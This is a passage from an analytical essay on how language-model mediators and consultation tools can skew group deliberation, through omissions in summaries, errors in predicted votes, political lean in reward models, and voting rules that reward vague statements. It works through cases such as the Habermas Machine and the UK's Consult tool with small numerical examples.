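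DeliberationBank showed no such order effect. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested two models on up to 1,000 comments and found no trend, although its introduction lists order bias among its findings. *When Bigger Isn't Better* found no order effect among news articles either. This is probably because comments and articles repeat one another. If the model misses a comment in the middle, one near the top has probably made the same point, so the summary still covers it. The parliamentary study, by contrast, credited a speaker only if the summary attributed the point to that speaker. Order is therefore less of a concern for an organizer who wants to know which arguments came up than for one who wants to know who made them.

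### Why the audits disagree about direction

| Audit | Material | Baseline for fairness | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Political tweets | The mix of tweets | Left |
| Vijay and colleagues | US news | The model's own partisan summaries | Mostly left |
| Zhang and colleagues | Centrist news | Left and right reports on the same event | Nearly neutral, Gemini slightly right of the others |
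| *When Bigger Isn't Better* | News from left, center and right | A third for each group | Mostly right |
| Cunningham and colleagues | European Parliament debates | Equal accuracy for every speaker | Left in three of five models |

The audits' use of different models explains only part of their disagreement. The Gemma 3 family leaned right in the multi-news study, yet its 12-billion-parameter model made posts more favorable to feminism and abortion in the audit of edited posts. The type of text also matters, because a news article, unlike a tweet written to express an opinion, may reveal its politics only through which facts it includes.

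The definitions of fairness can also conflict. If a model gives half of its summary to the 14 supporters of closure and half to the six opponents, the summary is fair by an equal-space standard but 20 percentage points too favorable to the opponents by a proportional one. Studies also label "left" and "right" differently. One uses the newspaper, another a classifier's reading of a sentence, and a third the speaker's party. It would therefore be a mistake to count how many audits found a left lean and how many found a right one.

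An organizer can avoid most of these problems by testing the model on the question at hand. She could have it summarize 14 comments for a proposal and six against, then 14 against and six for, and ask people from both sides to check which reasons are missing. If the summaries leave out more of the smaller side's reasons both times, the model neglects minority opinions. If they leave out more of the supporters' reasons both times, or more of the opponents', the model is slanted on that question.

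### Summaries in government consultations

The UK government already uses language models to analyze consultations. Its Incubator for AI, a team that builds software for the public sector, developed Consult, a tool that proposes a list of themes from the responses to each question. Officials edit the list, then a language model labels each response with the themes it contains. Consult shows how often each theme came up and keeps the original responses available to read.

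In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested the Consult tool on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures and found it generally good at matching responses to themes. On their *Insights* page, the team adds that Consult had little effect on the ranking of themes compared with a manual review, but that officials found approving the list of themes mentally demanding. That is a concern because a theme missing from the list will not be counted.

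A larger test covered a consultation by the Department for Work and Pensions on reforming health and disability benefits. According to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people checked the labels on 87,738 responses. They compared labels using the F1 score, which is

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

where *TP* is the number of themes that Consult and the reviewer both chose, *FP* the number that only Consult chose, and *FN* the number that only the reviewer chose. If Consult chooses A and B and the reviewer chooses A, B and C, the score is 4/5, or 0.8.

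Consult's average score was 0.816, and reviewers left its labels unchanged for 73% of responses. Two reviewers checking the same response scored only 0.710 against each other. This comparison favors Consult, although the evaluation cites it as a sign that Consult is at least as good as a human process. The reviewers started from Consult's labels, so Consult differs from a reviewer only by that person's changes, while two reviewers can differ by the changes of both. The reviewers also spent a median of 19 seconds on a response, so they may have accepted labels they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

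The reviewers added 19,047 theme labels and removed 6,498, so by their standard Consult was about three times as likely to miss a theme as to add one wrongly. These omissions hardly affected the ranking of common themes, which moved by half a place on average. But that check excluded themes that came up in fewer than 5% of responses, so on a question with 5,000 responses, almost 250 people could raise a point that the check left out. Excluding rare themes makes sense when measuring changes in rank, because a few responses can move a rare theme a long way, but DeliberationBank suggests that models do worst on rare themes.

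Reviewers could also mark a response as fitting none of the listed themes, which they did 4.5% of the time. The evaluation presents this as reassuring, and it is somewhat, but a broad theme such as "concerns about the reforms" would fit almost any objection without showing what the objection was.

The evaluation's headline finding of no evidence of bias comes from comparing people who reported a health condition or disability with people who didn't. That comparison is sensible for this consultation, but it doesn't test for political slant. Consult could miss more of the reasons given by opponents of the reforms than of those given by supporters and still do equally well for both groups, especially if each group included many opponents and many supporters.

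The Department for Transport developed a second tool, the CAT, with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Its evaluation improves on Consult's in one way, because the human analysts in part of it couldn't see the tool's output and so couldn't be influenced by it. The evaluation defines bias as lower accuracy for people with certain protected characteristics, the traits covered by equality law. According to Computer Weekly, the report warns that a model may do worse on responses in poor English or with a lot of slang. As with rude comments, this could hurt one side of a debate more than the other, and a comparison by age or sex would not necessarily reveal it.

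Beth Simone Noveck argues in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026) that people should be able to trace a summary back to the evidence and challenge how it represents them. Consult partly meets the first demand, since it lets officials read the responses behind each theme. To meet the second, the government could show respondents the themes it had assigned to them and let them object. If respondents also said whether they supported the proposal, officials could compare the number of missing themes on each side. This would test whether the omissions favor one side, which these evaluations didn't measure.

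## How errors in predicted votes can favour one side

Some mediators write many drafts, predict how each member would vote on them, and use those predictions to choose the few that the group sees. They do this partly to save members time. The Habermas Machine's 64 drafts would run to about 8,000 words, far too much to read and rank in a 15-minute round. Prediction also improves the result. Bakker and colleagues' system did significantly better than a similar one without the final ranking step.

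Tessler and colleagues call the simulated election fair because "each participant's vote has equal weight". But these votes are predictions, so members don't have equal influence if the model predicts some members' votes more accurately than others'.

### A majority that loses half the time

Suppose three of five members prefer statement R and two prefer statement L. The model always predicts the L supporters correctly. It predicts each R supporter correctly only 80% of the time, and its errors are independent. With two candidates, the Schulze method is a simple majority vote, so R needs three predicted votes. It gets them only if the model is right about all three of its supporters:

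0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

R has a real majority but wins only about 51% of the time. If the error rates are swapped, R always wins, because its three votes are always predicted correctly and any error in predicting an L supporter's vote adds to its lead.

Larger groups can make the problem worse. If 600 of 1,000 members prefer R and the model's errors are independent, the model will predict about 480 votes for R, and R will win only about 2% of the time. If the model instead misread either all R supporters or none, R would win 80% of the time in a group of any size. Real errors probably fall between these two cases, since the same model makes all the predictions.

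A fairer voting rule can't solve this, because it would still have only the predicted ballots as input. Two predicted ballots for R and three for L could come from a group that prefers L, or from a group that prefers R but has one member whose vote was predicted wrongly. A rule that gave R the win would correct the error in the second group but overturn a real majority in the first.

Errors in predicting a minority's votes can also change the outcome, even when the minority would lose a vote on the main question. Suppose three neighbors want to close their street to cars and two don't. Two of the supporters prefer a draft with no exemptions. The third supporter and both opponents prefer one that exempts deliveries, so the exemptions should win by three votes to two. If the model always predicts the supporters correctly but predicts each opponent correctly only 80% of the time, the exemptions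 win only 64% of the time, because both opponents must be predicted correctly.

### Whose votes are harder to predict

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, fine-tuned six models on choices that Brazilian volunteers had made between policies from the 2022 presidential candidates' programs. The models trained on half of the 267 participants and predicted the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political orientation. The best model predicted about 77% of the choices correctly. All six predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives or centrists, and college-educated people more accurately than others.

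These gaps appeared even when the training data contained equal numbers from each group, so recruiting more conservatives would not necessarily close them. The liberals may have agreed with one another more, which would make them easier to predict from a label. A mediator has more information than a label, because it reads what each member wrote. Gudiño and colleagues also found that predictions sometimes changed with the order of the two options. A mediator can avoid this problem by scoring each draft separately, as the Habermas Machine's reward model does.

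The left isn't always easier to predict. In *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), five models predicted how members of the European Parliament had voted. Accuracy generally peaked for centrist and liberal groups, but it was higher for the far right than for the far left. Naming a member's political group in the prompt improved accuracy most at the extremes, which suggests that some of the gap came from missing information. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) compared a language model's voting advice with that of an expert formula based on the same criteria. The two agreed particularly often for supporters of the AfD, a far-right German party, although this agreement doesn't measure how well the model predicts votes.

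How well a model predicts a person's vote may also depend less on their politics than on how unusual their judgments are. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had models imitate individual people's judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. People were harder to predict if they diverged from the consensus or often answered "neutral". If the same is true in deliberation, a mediator will make most of its errors about dissenters and undecided members. Their votes can decide which version of the majority's proposal wins, as in the example of the delivery exemptions.

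Combining many predictions doesn't cancel out errors that all go the same way. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) found that during the 2024 US presidential election, the median model prediction put Kamala Harris's favorability at about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polls. The overestimate persisted over time.

### Political lean in reward models

A reward model with a political lean can produce the same pattern of errors as in the example with R and L. Suppose it scores left-leaning statements half a point too high for everyone. It will then predict that a member who prefers the right-leaning statement by 0.3 points prefers the left-leaning one by 0.2, but it will never predict the wrong vote for a member who prefers the left-leaning statement. The right-leaning statement therefore loses its mildest supporters in the predicted vote, which may change the result if the vote is close.

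Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) reported early evidence of such a lean in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, each pair containing a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. Three open reward models trained on ordinary human preference data all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

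The researchers then tried to remove subjective preferences from the training. They trained base models of three sizes separately on each of four sets of true and false statements, such as scientific facts, after removing the little political content they found. Of the 12 resulting reward models, 11 still scored left-leaning statements higher, and larger models usually leaned further left. The lean was strong on climate, energy and labor unions, but on taxes the models scored the right-leaning statements higher.

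Fulay and colleagues could not explain the result. Differences in writing style accounted for little of it, except perhaps in one of the four datasets. The political statements could have contributed to it, since GPT-3.5 may have written more convincing ones for the left.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the usual alignment aims of making a model helpful, honest and harmless rest on assumptions that strongly correlate with left-leaning principles. That might explain a lean in models trained on human preferences, but it less clearly explains the reversal on taxes.

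Some of the lean may come from pretraining. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Models built on Llama put more weight on words about individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

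Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both families on identical data. With about 77,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the gap narrowed but didn't close. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and even then models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two. A participant who ranks four statements supplies six pairs, so 100,000 pairs would take almost 17,000 rankings. A team that trains a mediator only on its own participants' rankings could easily have fewer.

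The Llama-based models also favored words about authority and fairness, while the Gemma-based ones favored words about care, loyalty and sanctity. American research on moral values usually links care and fairness to liberals and authority, loyalty and sanctity to conservatives, so each family favored some values from both sides. Still, if a mediator's reward model inherited a preference for words about freedom, it could overrate drafts that appeal to freedom, whichever side they came from.

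In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven reward models score the possible answers to 493 survey questions, turned the scores into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models differed in how well they matched people overall but tended to match the same groups best. They matched Southerners with less formal education best, and people with more extreme political ideologies were among the groups they matched worst. Elle found no evidence that prompting could steer the models away from their biases.

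Elle's seven models included UltraRM and three from OpenAssistant. UltraRM and an OpenAssistant model were also among the three that leaned left in the 2024 study. Both findings can be right because they measure different things. Elle's method would favor groups whose answers are spread out if a model gave the answers similar scores. A model could therefore match a group's spread of answers and still score the left-leaning statement higher in most pairs.

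All of this evidence is indirect, because these reward models score a text without any information about who will read it. A personalized reward model also takes the member's own opinion as input and is trained to predict how that member would rank texts, which should weaken any general lean. Researchers could test whether a lean remains by comparing the model's predicted rankings with people's real ones, separately for supporters and opponents of each proposal. The data DeepMind has published from its experiments would be a good place to start.

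### What the Habermas Machine's designers propose

Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They write that fairness requires the model to be equally accurate for everyone, and that a better aggregation rule can correct some errors but can't fully remove a bias in the predictions. They worry most about people from underrepresented groups and people who struggle to express their views. For example, people over 65 were underrepresented in the training sample. Older people in Britain vote Conservative more often than younger people, so if the model is less accurate for them, the errors could favour the left.

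Using a newer chatbot would not necessarily help. According to *habermas machine*, Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted people's rankings significantly worse than the Habermas Machine's small reward model, even though both received the same written opinions. Current models are much stronger and may do better, but an organizer who builds a mediator by prompting one should test its predictions first.

The team suggests showing members the predictions during the discussion so they can correct them. In the example, an R supporter who saw a predicted vote for L could change it. This would work only if people checked carefully, and checking a ranking of 16 drafts is tedious. When reviewers checked the labels from Consult, the UK government's consultation tool, they spent a median of 19 seconds on each response and usually changed nothing. If one side's members were more willing to make corrections, the remedy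 would create a new imbalance.

The mediator could also ask a member a clarifying question when its prediction of that person's preferences is uncertain. This would take less of people's time, but it would miss wrong predictions made with high confidence, which a model with a political lean might produce.

The third proposal is to replace each single guess with a range of possibilities and the model's confidence in each. Suppose the mediator sometimes mistakes R supporters for L supporters. To allow for this known error, it counts each predicted L vote as three-quarters of a vote for L and a quarter for R. If it misreads one R supporter, the predicted ballots are two for R and three for L, which count as 2.75 votes for R and 2.25 for L. R wins, and its overall chance of winning rises from 51% to about 90%.

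But a group with three L supporters and two R supporters would produce the same predicted ballots 64% of the time, and R would win in those cases too. Ranges therefore help most when the mediator has good evidence about how common each view is and how often it misreads each side. Without that evidence, ranges may only change which side the errors favor.

### What a real vote can and cannot repair

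Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue for keeping language models out of formal democratic decisions. They doubt that a model can yet reliably predict a particular person's judgments, and they ask what reason the losing side would have to accept a result the model produced. The losers of an ordinary vote can see that they lost, but they can't inspect how a language model reached its answer, and another run might give a different one.

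This criticism is only partly right about the Habermas Machine, because its voting rule is explicit and anyone with the ballots could repeat the count. But a member who loses a simulated election can't tell whether the predicted ballots were accurate. Showing people the predictions, as the designers suggest, would partly answer this objection too.

The main protection in the experiments by Tessler and colleagues was that the members' own rankings, not the simulated election, normally decided which shortlisted statement won. If both R and L reach the shortlist, R wins by three votes to two, however badly the model predicted the votes. A mediator that shows people only its predicted winner lacks this protection.

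Participants can't vote for a draft that was left off the shortlist. Suppose the machine fills a shortlist of four by running four simulated elections, each between a version of R and a version of L. L wins each election about 49% of the time. If the errors are independent, L takes all four places only about 6% of the time, and R nearly always wins the real vote. But if the model makes the same errors in each election, L takes all four places about 49% of the time. Repeated errors seem likely, because the model reads the same five opinions every time.

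The members would then choose among four versions of L, and might endorse the winner quite strongly if it was a decent compromise. Lazar and Manuali make a similar point about another system, in which 84% of participants said their assigned statement captured their view of abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". They note that people might have endorsed a different set of statements more. In the Habermas Machine, members can ask for the missing position in their critiques, but the revised drafts have to get through another simulated election that uses the same reward model.

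An organizer could check for this problem by adding to each shortlist one draft that had lost the simulated election, without telling members which one it was. If members often ranked the losing draft first, and those drafts usually came from the same side of the debate, the predictions would probably be favouring the other side.

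## What maximizing endorsement favours

Even a mediator that has no political lean and predicts every member's vote correctly needs a rule for choosing one statement based on those votes. That rule can favor some kinds of statement over others. For example, it might favor vague statements over specific ones, whatever the subject.

A mediator that maximizes endorsement chooses the statement *s* with the highest value of

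W(u1(s), u2(s), ..., un(s))

where each *u* is how strongly one member endorses *s*, and *W* combines the members' endorsements into a single score. The obvious choice for *W* is the sum. Under the sum, three members who gain a point each outweigh one who loses two. The minimum counts only the least satisfied member, an idea usually associated with the philosopher John Rawls. Bakker and colleagues used a formula that covers both and everything in between:

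W = [(u1^(1−α) + ... + un^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

At α = 0 the formula gives the average, which ranks statements the same way as the sum. At α = 1 it is undefined, and the product of the scores replaces it. As α grows, low scores count for more, and in the limit only the lowest score matters.

Pairwise majority compares two statements at a time and counts how many members prefer each, ignoring how strongly they prefer it. It doesn't strictly fit the formula, because a statement's success depends on which others are on the ballot. The Habermas Machine uses a rule of this kind, the Schulze method. Tessler, Evans and colleagues explain that rankings are attractive because adding up scores assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's, and rewards people who exaggerate.

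In this invented example, five members score three statements from 1 to 7:

| Statement | Endorsements | Sum | Minimum | Scores of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific majority plan | 7, 7, 7, 2, 2 | 25 | 2 | 3 |
| Vague statement | 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| Detailed compromise | 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 | 24 | 3 | 3 |

The plan has the highest total score, by one point. It also wins by pairwise majority, since the first three members prefer it to either alternative. The vague statement has the highest minimum score and the most members scoring it at 5 or more.

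The compromise doesn't score highest at any value of α. The plan scores highest until α reaches about 0.3, and the vague statement does after that. The compromise has the same sum as the vague statement but spreads it less evenly, so it scores lower at every α above zero.

A better compromise could win under most of these rules. If it scored 6, 6, 6, 5, 5, it would have the highest sum, the highest minimum and the most scores of 5 or more. But it would still lose to the plan under pairwise majority, because three members would score it one point lower and the size of the other two members' gains wouldn't count.

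### What happened when Bakker and colleagues changed the rule

Bakker and colleagues varied α during training so that their system could work with different rules. They then had it choose statements by the average, the product and the minimum, and asked people to rate them. If the rule mattered, the statements chosen by each rule should have scored best on that rule's own measure. For example, those chosen by the minimum should have done best for the least satisfied member.

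No rule beat the others on its own measure. In the only comparison that clearly differed from chance, statements chosen by the average did better for the least satisfied member than those chosen by the minimum, even though the minimum rule is meant to favour that member.

Bakker and colleagues suggest that choosing statements by their average rating already raises the lowest ratings, so the rules produce similar results. Their other data fit this explanation. On questions that divided a group, everyone at least slightly agreed with 41% of the statements chosen by the average, compared with 32% of drafts that the system hadn't selected. Only about half of the questions in that evaluation divided a group, and on the rest the rules had little room to produce different results.

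The way the scores were trained may also have put the minimum at a disadvantage. The reward model learned from pairs of statements rated by the same person. Adding three points to all of Anna's scores would leave every such comparison unchanged, so the training can't determine whether Anna's 5 is higher than Ben's 4. This doesn't affect which statement has the highest sum, because three extra points for Anna raise every total equally. But if Ben's scores are all low enough that his is always the lowest, the minimum picks his favorite. The minimum also depends on a single prediction, so one error can decide the result.

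In the experiment, changing the rule made no detectable difference to this system, which chose from 16 drafts by the same model. The rule could matter more with more varied drafts. Bakker and colleagues didn't test pairwise majority, which DeepMind later adopted.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes a way to help the least satisfied member while the model is still writing. It uses a model to predict how each participant alone would continue the text. This offers more ways to raise the lowest satisfaction than choosing among a handful of finished drafts. However, the prompts ask for fewer than 50 tokens, or roughly 40 words, which leaves little room for a detailed compromise.

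### Does the objective reward vagueness?

Suppose a draft promises to make the street safer, which could mean closing it to cars or adding speed bumps. Anna scores closure at 7 and speed bumps at 1, and Ben scores them the other way round. If both think the two readings are equally likely, the vague draft has an expected score of 4 for each of them.

The sum is 8, the same as for either specific plan, so vagueness doesn't raise it. In general, if members agree on how likely each reading is and score a vague draft by what they expect from it, its sum is an average of the sums for its readings and can't exceed the best of them. In this example, however, the minimum score rises from 1 to 4. If Anna and Ben each assume that the draft means what they want, both score it at 7, and it wins under any rule.

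Political scientists have similarly modelled vague campaign promises as gambles. In these models, vagueness helps a candidate if voters like risk or read their own wishes into the promise, and hurts if voters dislike uncertainty.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues found that the Habermas Machine's more ambiguous statements got less strong agreement without winning over opponents. This seems to fit the gamble better than the wishful reading. In the table above, by contrast, the vague statement wins because it raises the two opponents' scores from 2 to 5 and 4.

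Other systems also show signs of vagueness. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that writes statements to win agreement within a group. In early tests, some of its statements took no position, and one said only that abortion is a sensitive and controversial topic. The researchers added a filter for such statements, but it caught none in the main trial. The hedging that models learn in post-training could also explain the vague statements.

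In the *Agora* experiment, 44 students had to maximize endorsement of policies they drafted on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers. A language model predicted how 90 interviewees would respond to each revision, and the students whose policies got the most support earned a $50 bonus. One group could also hear the interviewees' reasons. Both groups raised predicted support from about 50% to 70–75%.

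The students who couldn't hear the reasons wrote statements of somewhat lower quality (0.35 versus 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, p = 0.053). One of these students described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning". But most of the difference in quality came from how often the statements acknowledged other views, and the two groups' statements were about equally specific. Both groups were trying to maximize support, so comparing them can't show whether that goal made the statements vaguer.

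The risk probably grows with the size of the group. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that simply extending the Habermas Machine to large groups and optimizing for endorsement could produce "short, bland statements". At least under rules that protect the least satisfied member, this is because a larger group is less likely to accept any given detail unanimously. If each member independently has a 95% chance of accepting a detail, all members of a group of five will accept it 77% of the time, but all members of a group of 100 will accept it less than 1% of the time.

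### The median and the status quo

A rule can also favor a particular place on the scale of opinion. Suppose five neighbors' views on closing their street are at 2, 2, 3, 6 and 7 on a scale, and each prefers statements closer to their own view. A statement at 3 beats any other in a pairwise majority vote, because the neighbors at 3, 6 and 7 prefer it to anything lower, and those at 2, 2 and 3 prefer it to anything higher. This is an example of the median voter theorem.

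Maximizing the sum also gives 3 if endorsement falls in proportion to distance. If it falls with the square of the distance, so that people strongly dislike distant positions, maximizing the sum gives the average, which is 4. Maximizing the minimum gives 4.5, halfway between the two extremes. A mediator with no lean could therefore recommend anything from 3 to 4.5, depending on the seemingly technical choice of how to model and combine endorsement.

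The Habermas Machine's statements seem closer to the average of the group's views than to the median. Its first drafts gave minorities a weight about equal to their share of the group, as an average does, whereas the median would usually fall among the majority's views. The machine's voting rule is majoritarian, but it can only choose among the drafts that the generative model writes.

A bias toward the status quo is clearest under a unanimity rule, which lets any member block a change. If each of five members independently has an 80% chance of supporting a change, it passes 94% of the time under majority rule and 33% of the time under unanimity. For this reason, political scientists expect policy to change less often where more people hold a veto.

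Maximizing the minimum score resembles a unanimity rule, but it has no default outcome. Suppose a proposed change scores 6, 6, 6, 6, 3 and leaving things alone scores 2, 2, 2, 2, 5. The fifth member would block the change under unanimity, but the change wins under the minimum rule because its lowest score is 3 and the status quo's is 2. The minimum rule favors the status quo only when a change would leave somebody worse off than anybody is now. It could still protect existing policy indirectly by favoring statements too vague for a council to act on.

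Bakker and colleagues published examples that favour both the status quo and change. On smoking, their system's statement opposed a ban at home but supported one in public places, which is roughly what British law already provided. On house prices, it called for government subsidies, which most of the five participants wanted. That statement was also specific, copying one participant's opinion almost word for word, including a remark about not wanting a "handout to the idle". In the virtual citizens' assembly, the clearest shifts in opinion were toward action. This evidence is thin, but it gives little support to the idea that these systems generally favour the status quo.

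### Leaving out what divides people

Suppose a draft about the street has one part on closing it and another on planting trees. The five members score the closure 7, 7, 7, 1 and 1, they all score the trees 6, and each member's score for the whole draft is the average of their scores for its parts. They then score the draft with both parts 6.5, 6.5, 6.5, 3.5 and 3.5. If the draft includes only the trees, everyone scores it 6.

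Including closure lowers the sum from 30 to 26.5 and the minimum from 6 to 3.5. Both rules therefore drop the question, although three of the five members strongly want closure and pairwise majority would keep it.

A mediator that works on a single yes-or-no question can't easily avoid the question, but it can leave out details. Two of the four participants who discussed smoking at home had mentioned the need to protect children, but the system's statement omitted children. A version of the system without the selection step produced a draft that proposed a ban only in homes where children were present. All four participants, including the one who wanted a complete ban, rated this draft lower than the statement that omitted children, so every rule discussed so far would have chosen that statement. The participants seem to have been content with it, but a council that read it would not learn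 that two of them had raised the issue of protecting children.

Instructions can encourage such omissions. Fish and colleagues told their model to avoid anything a group member fundamentally disagreed with. This makes sense in their system, which first sorts people into like-minded groups. In a divided group, the same instruction could remove the question people had met to discuss. No study seems to have compared the most divisive points in a group's opinions with the points in the winning draft, so it is unclear how often this happens.

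### Wording that pleases without representing anyone

A well-written statement may win because people like how it sounds, even if a plainer one represents the members slightly better. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, since the statements that won more agreement were also rated excellent in quality more often. They also worry that confident or authoritative participants could gain extra influence if raters mistake those qualities for a good argument. But style can't fully explain agreement, because members agreed less with statements that ignored their opinions.

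Chooi and colleagues report a more worrying result, based on a different test of common ground called the proportional veto core. A coalition can block a statement if its members all prefer a large enough share of the alternatives to it. A coalition with 40% of the group must agree on more than 60% of the alternatives, and one with 10% must agree on more than 90%.

In the table of three statements, the last two members prefer both the vague statement and the compromise to the plan. They can block the plan because they are 40% of the group and prefer 67% of the statements to it. The first two members can likewise block the vague statement, because they prefer the other two statements to it. The compromise, which lost under every other rule, is the only statement that no coalition can block. Three members prefer the plan to it, but they would need to prefer more than 40% of the statements to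 it, and the plan is only a third of them.

Chooi and colleagues prefer the veto test to the Schulze method because it prevents a slim majority from overriding everyone else. They imagine a ballot with 99 neutral statements that voters see as interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting statement, the Schulze method picks it, whereas even a small minority could block it under the veto test.

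However, the result depends heavily on which drafts are on the ballot. Suppose the model writes four vague statements, one plan and one compromise. The last two members prefer the vague statements, which now make up 67% of the ballot, so they can block both the plan and the compromise, leaving only vague statements. A generative model that tends to write vague drafts would therefore also change which statements count as common ground.

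To compare voting rules, Chooi and colleagues had a language model play 100 people with different backgrounds, write a statement for each and rank all the statements. They scored each winning statement by how much harder blocking would have to become before no coalition could block it, so zero is best. The Schulze method's failures were small in practice. On abortion, it averaged 0.011, compared with 0.001 for a rule designed for the veto test and 0.061 for a random choice.

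A GPT model given only the topic scored 0.010 on abortion, about the same as the Schulze method. On five of the six topics, the statements it generated this way did better than those it generated when given 20 people's statements. A text can apparently pass for common ground without representing anyone in particular. But a language model simulated all the voters, and it may rate generic AI prose higher than people would.

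The generic statements did much worse when all the voters were conservative. On abortion, their score rose to 0.278 (higher is worse), compared with 0.175 for a random choice. Giving the model 20 of the group's statements to read only reduced the score to 0.231. Chooi and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that post-training fits models to the general population. A political lean in the model could have the same effect.

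### Several statements instead of one

Fish and colleagues' approach, generative social choice, produces a set of statements instead of one for everyone, and each statement represents an equal share of the people. If five members can have two statements, the system first scores each candidate statement by the least satisfied of the three members who like it most, and picks the statement with the highest score. In the table, that is the plan, which three members score at 7. The system then sets those three aside and writes a statement for the other two, who might also score their own position at 7.

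With perfect predictions and an ideal generative model, this process guarantees what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. If a group is large enough to deserve a statement, its members will never all rate their assigned statements below some level while all rating the same alternative at or above it.

Even a rule that selects a set of statements can favour vague ones if it counts each person's scores for the whole set. Suppose two people each have a specific statement that they score at 3 and the other scores at 0, while two vaguer statements score 2 with both. If each person's satisfaction is their total over the set, the vague pair wins 4 to 3. If each person counts only the statement assigned to them, the specific pair wins 3 to 2. Fish and colleagues chose the second approach for this reason.

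In their trial, 100 Americans wrote about abortion policy, and the system turned their views into five statements. Three clearly favored abortion rights, one clearly opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. Another 100 people then judged the statements, and 84% felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by the one assigned to them. On a scale from 0 to 6, people gave their assigned statements an average of 5.31, compared with 2.74 across all the statements they rated. Vague statements would probably have produced a smaller gap.

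Simply asking GPT-4o to write five statements worked nearly as well, with 78% feeling that well represented and an average rating of 5.15. Much of the benefit seems to come from having several statements rather than from the selection process. The researchers also assigned people to statements so as to maximize the ratings, which inflates the scores for both sets.

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) applies the same approach with a limit on total length, such as 100 words. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, the nine get 90% of the words, because an even split would mislead readers. The guarantee weakens gradually as the model's predictions get worse. In tests on drug reviews and a Polis discussion, the method beat four simpler ones on satisfaction and proportionality.

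A set of statements is useful to an official who wants to know what people think. It is less useful to neighbors who have to decide whether to support a street closure, because they would still need to choose between the statements.

### Asking both sides to approve equally

Stray judges neutrality by maximum equal approval. Under this standard there is still a single text, but people say whether it fairly includes their perspective, not whether they endorse it. Stray compares this with Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy. Real drafts will rarely get exactly equal approval from both sides, so a builder would probably maximize the approval of whichever side approves less. This again maximizes the minimum approval, but across sides instead of individuals.

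Changing the question matters more than changing the rule. Suppose the first three members in the table are one side, the last two are the other, and a score of 5 or more counts as approval. The plan and the compromise both get 100% approval from the first side and 0% from the second. The vague statement gets 100% and 50%, so it wins. But those scores measure endorsement, and if the members instead judged whether a text fairly included their views, the vague statement might do badly because it gives nobody's reasons, while a compromise that explained both sides' concerns could do well.

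Maximum equal approval requires someone to decide who the sides are. In a group of 95 supporters and five opponents, the five count for as much as the 95, and people who belong to neither side may not count at all. The veto test avoids this problem by protecting every coalition in proportion to its size. Stray designed maximum equal approval for chatbots that answer questions on controversial topics. Such an answer can be fair without recommending anything, but a group often needs a recommendation.

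### Is agreement the right goal?

Some critics object to the goal itself. Palomo Hernández argues that the Habermas Machine overemphasizes the desirability of agreement and reduces people's part in deliberation to writing and rating opinions in private. On this view, a better voting rule wouldn't help much, because participants would still do little of the deliberating themselves.

Sætra writes in Communications of the ACM that deliberative theory has moved on from Habermas's early focus on rational consensus and now gives more attention to pluralism and conflict. He argues that friction between people can help them understand the values behind a disagreement. A machine that removes this friction may produce wording that everyone accepts without addressing the underlying tensions. He also points out that DeepMind measured agreement and endorsement but not whether participants came to trust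 or respect each other more.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues accept part of this, agreeing that private, digital mediation lacks much of what builds trust between people who meet, although participants often reported learning about other viewpoints. Whether that loss matters surely depends on the purpose. An agreed text is more necessary for a residents' association that has to reply to the council than for a public debate about abortion.

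Their main reply is that common ground needn't mean shared beliefs. People can accept a statement for the purposes of a discussion without deeply believing it, and they can endorse a text that sets out where the group agrees and disagrees. A fair record of disagreement could help the group decide what to discuss or vote on next.

This is a good answer to the claim that any common statement must hide conflict, but it describes a possible mediator better than it describes the Habermas Machine. DeepMind trained the machine on how people ranked statements of a group's opinion, not on whether people thought the statements were fair records. Suppose a draft reports that three neighbors want the street closed because of near misses, that two oppose closure because of deliveries, and that all five want slower traffic. The neighbors might score it 6 or 7 as a record of their discussion but only 4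 as an expression of their own views. A mediator that maximizes agreement would discard it in favor of the vague statement. To avoid this, a builder could collect both ratings and train the mediator on the one that suits the group's purpose.

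## How a live facilitator shifts decisions by restating proposals

A facilitator in a live discussion mostly asks questions, recaps what people have said and checks whether they agree. It doesn't have to draft a statement or predict anyone's vote. But every recap, like a written summary, repeats some proposals and leaves out others, and the group hears it while members are still making up their minds.

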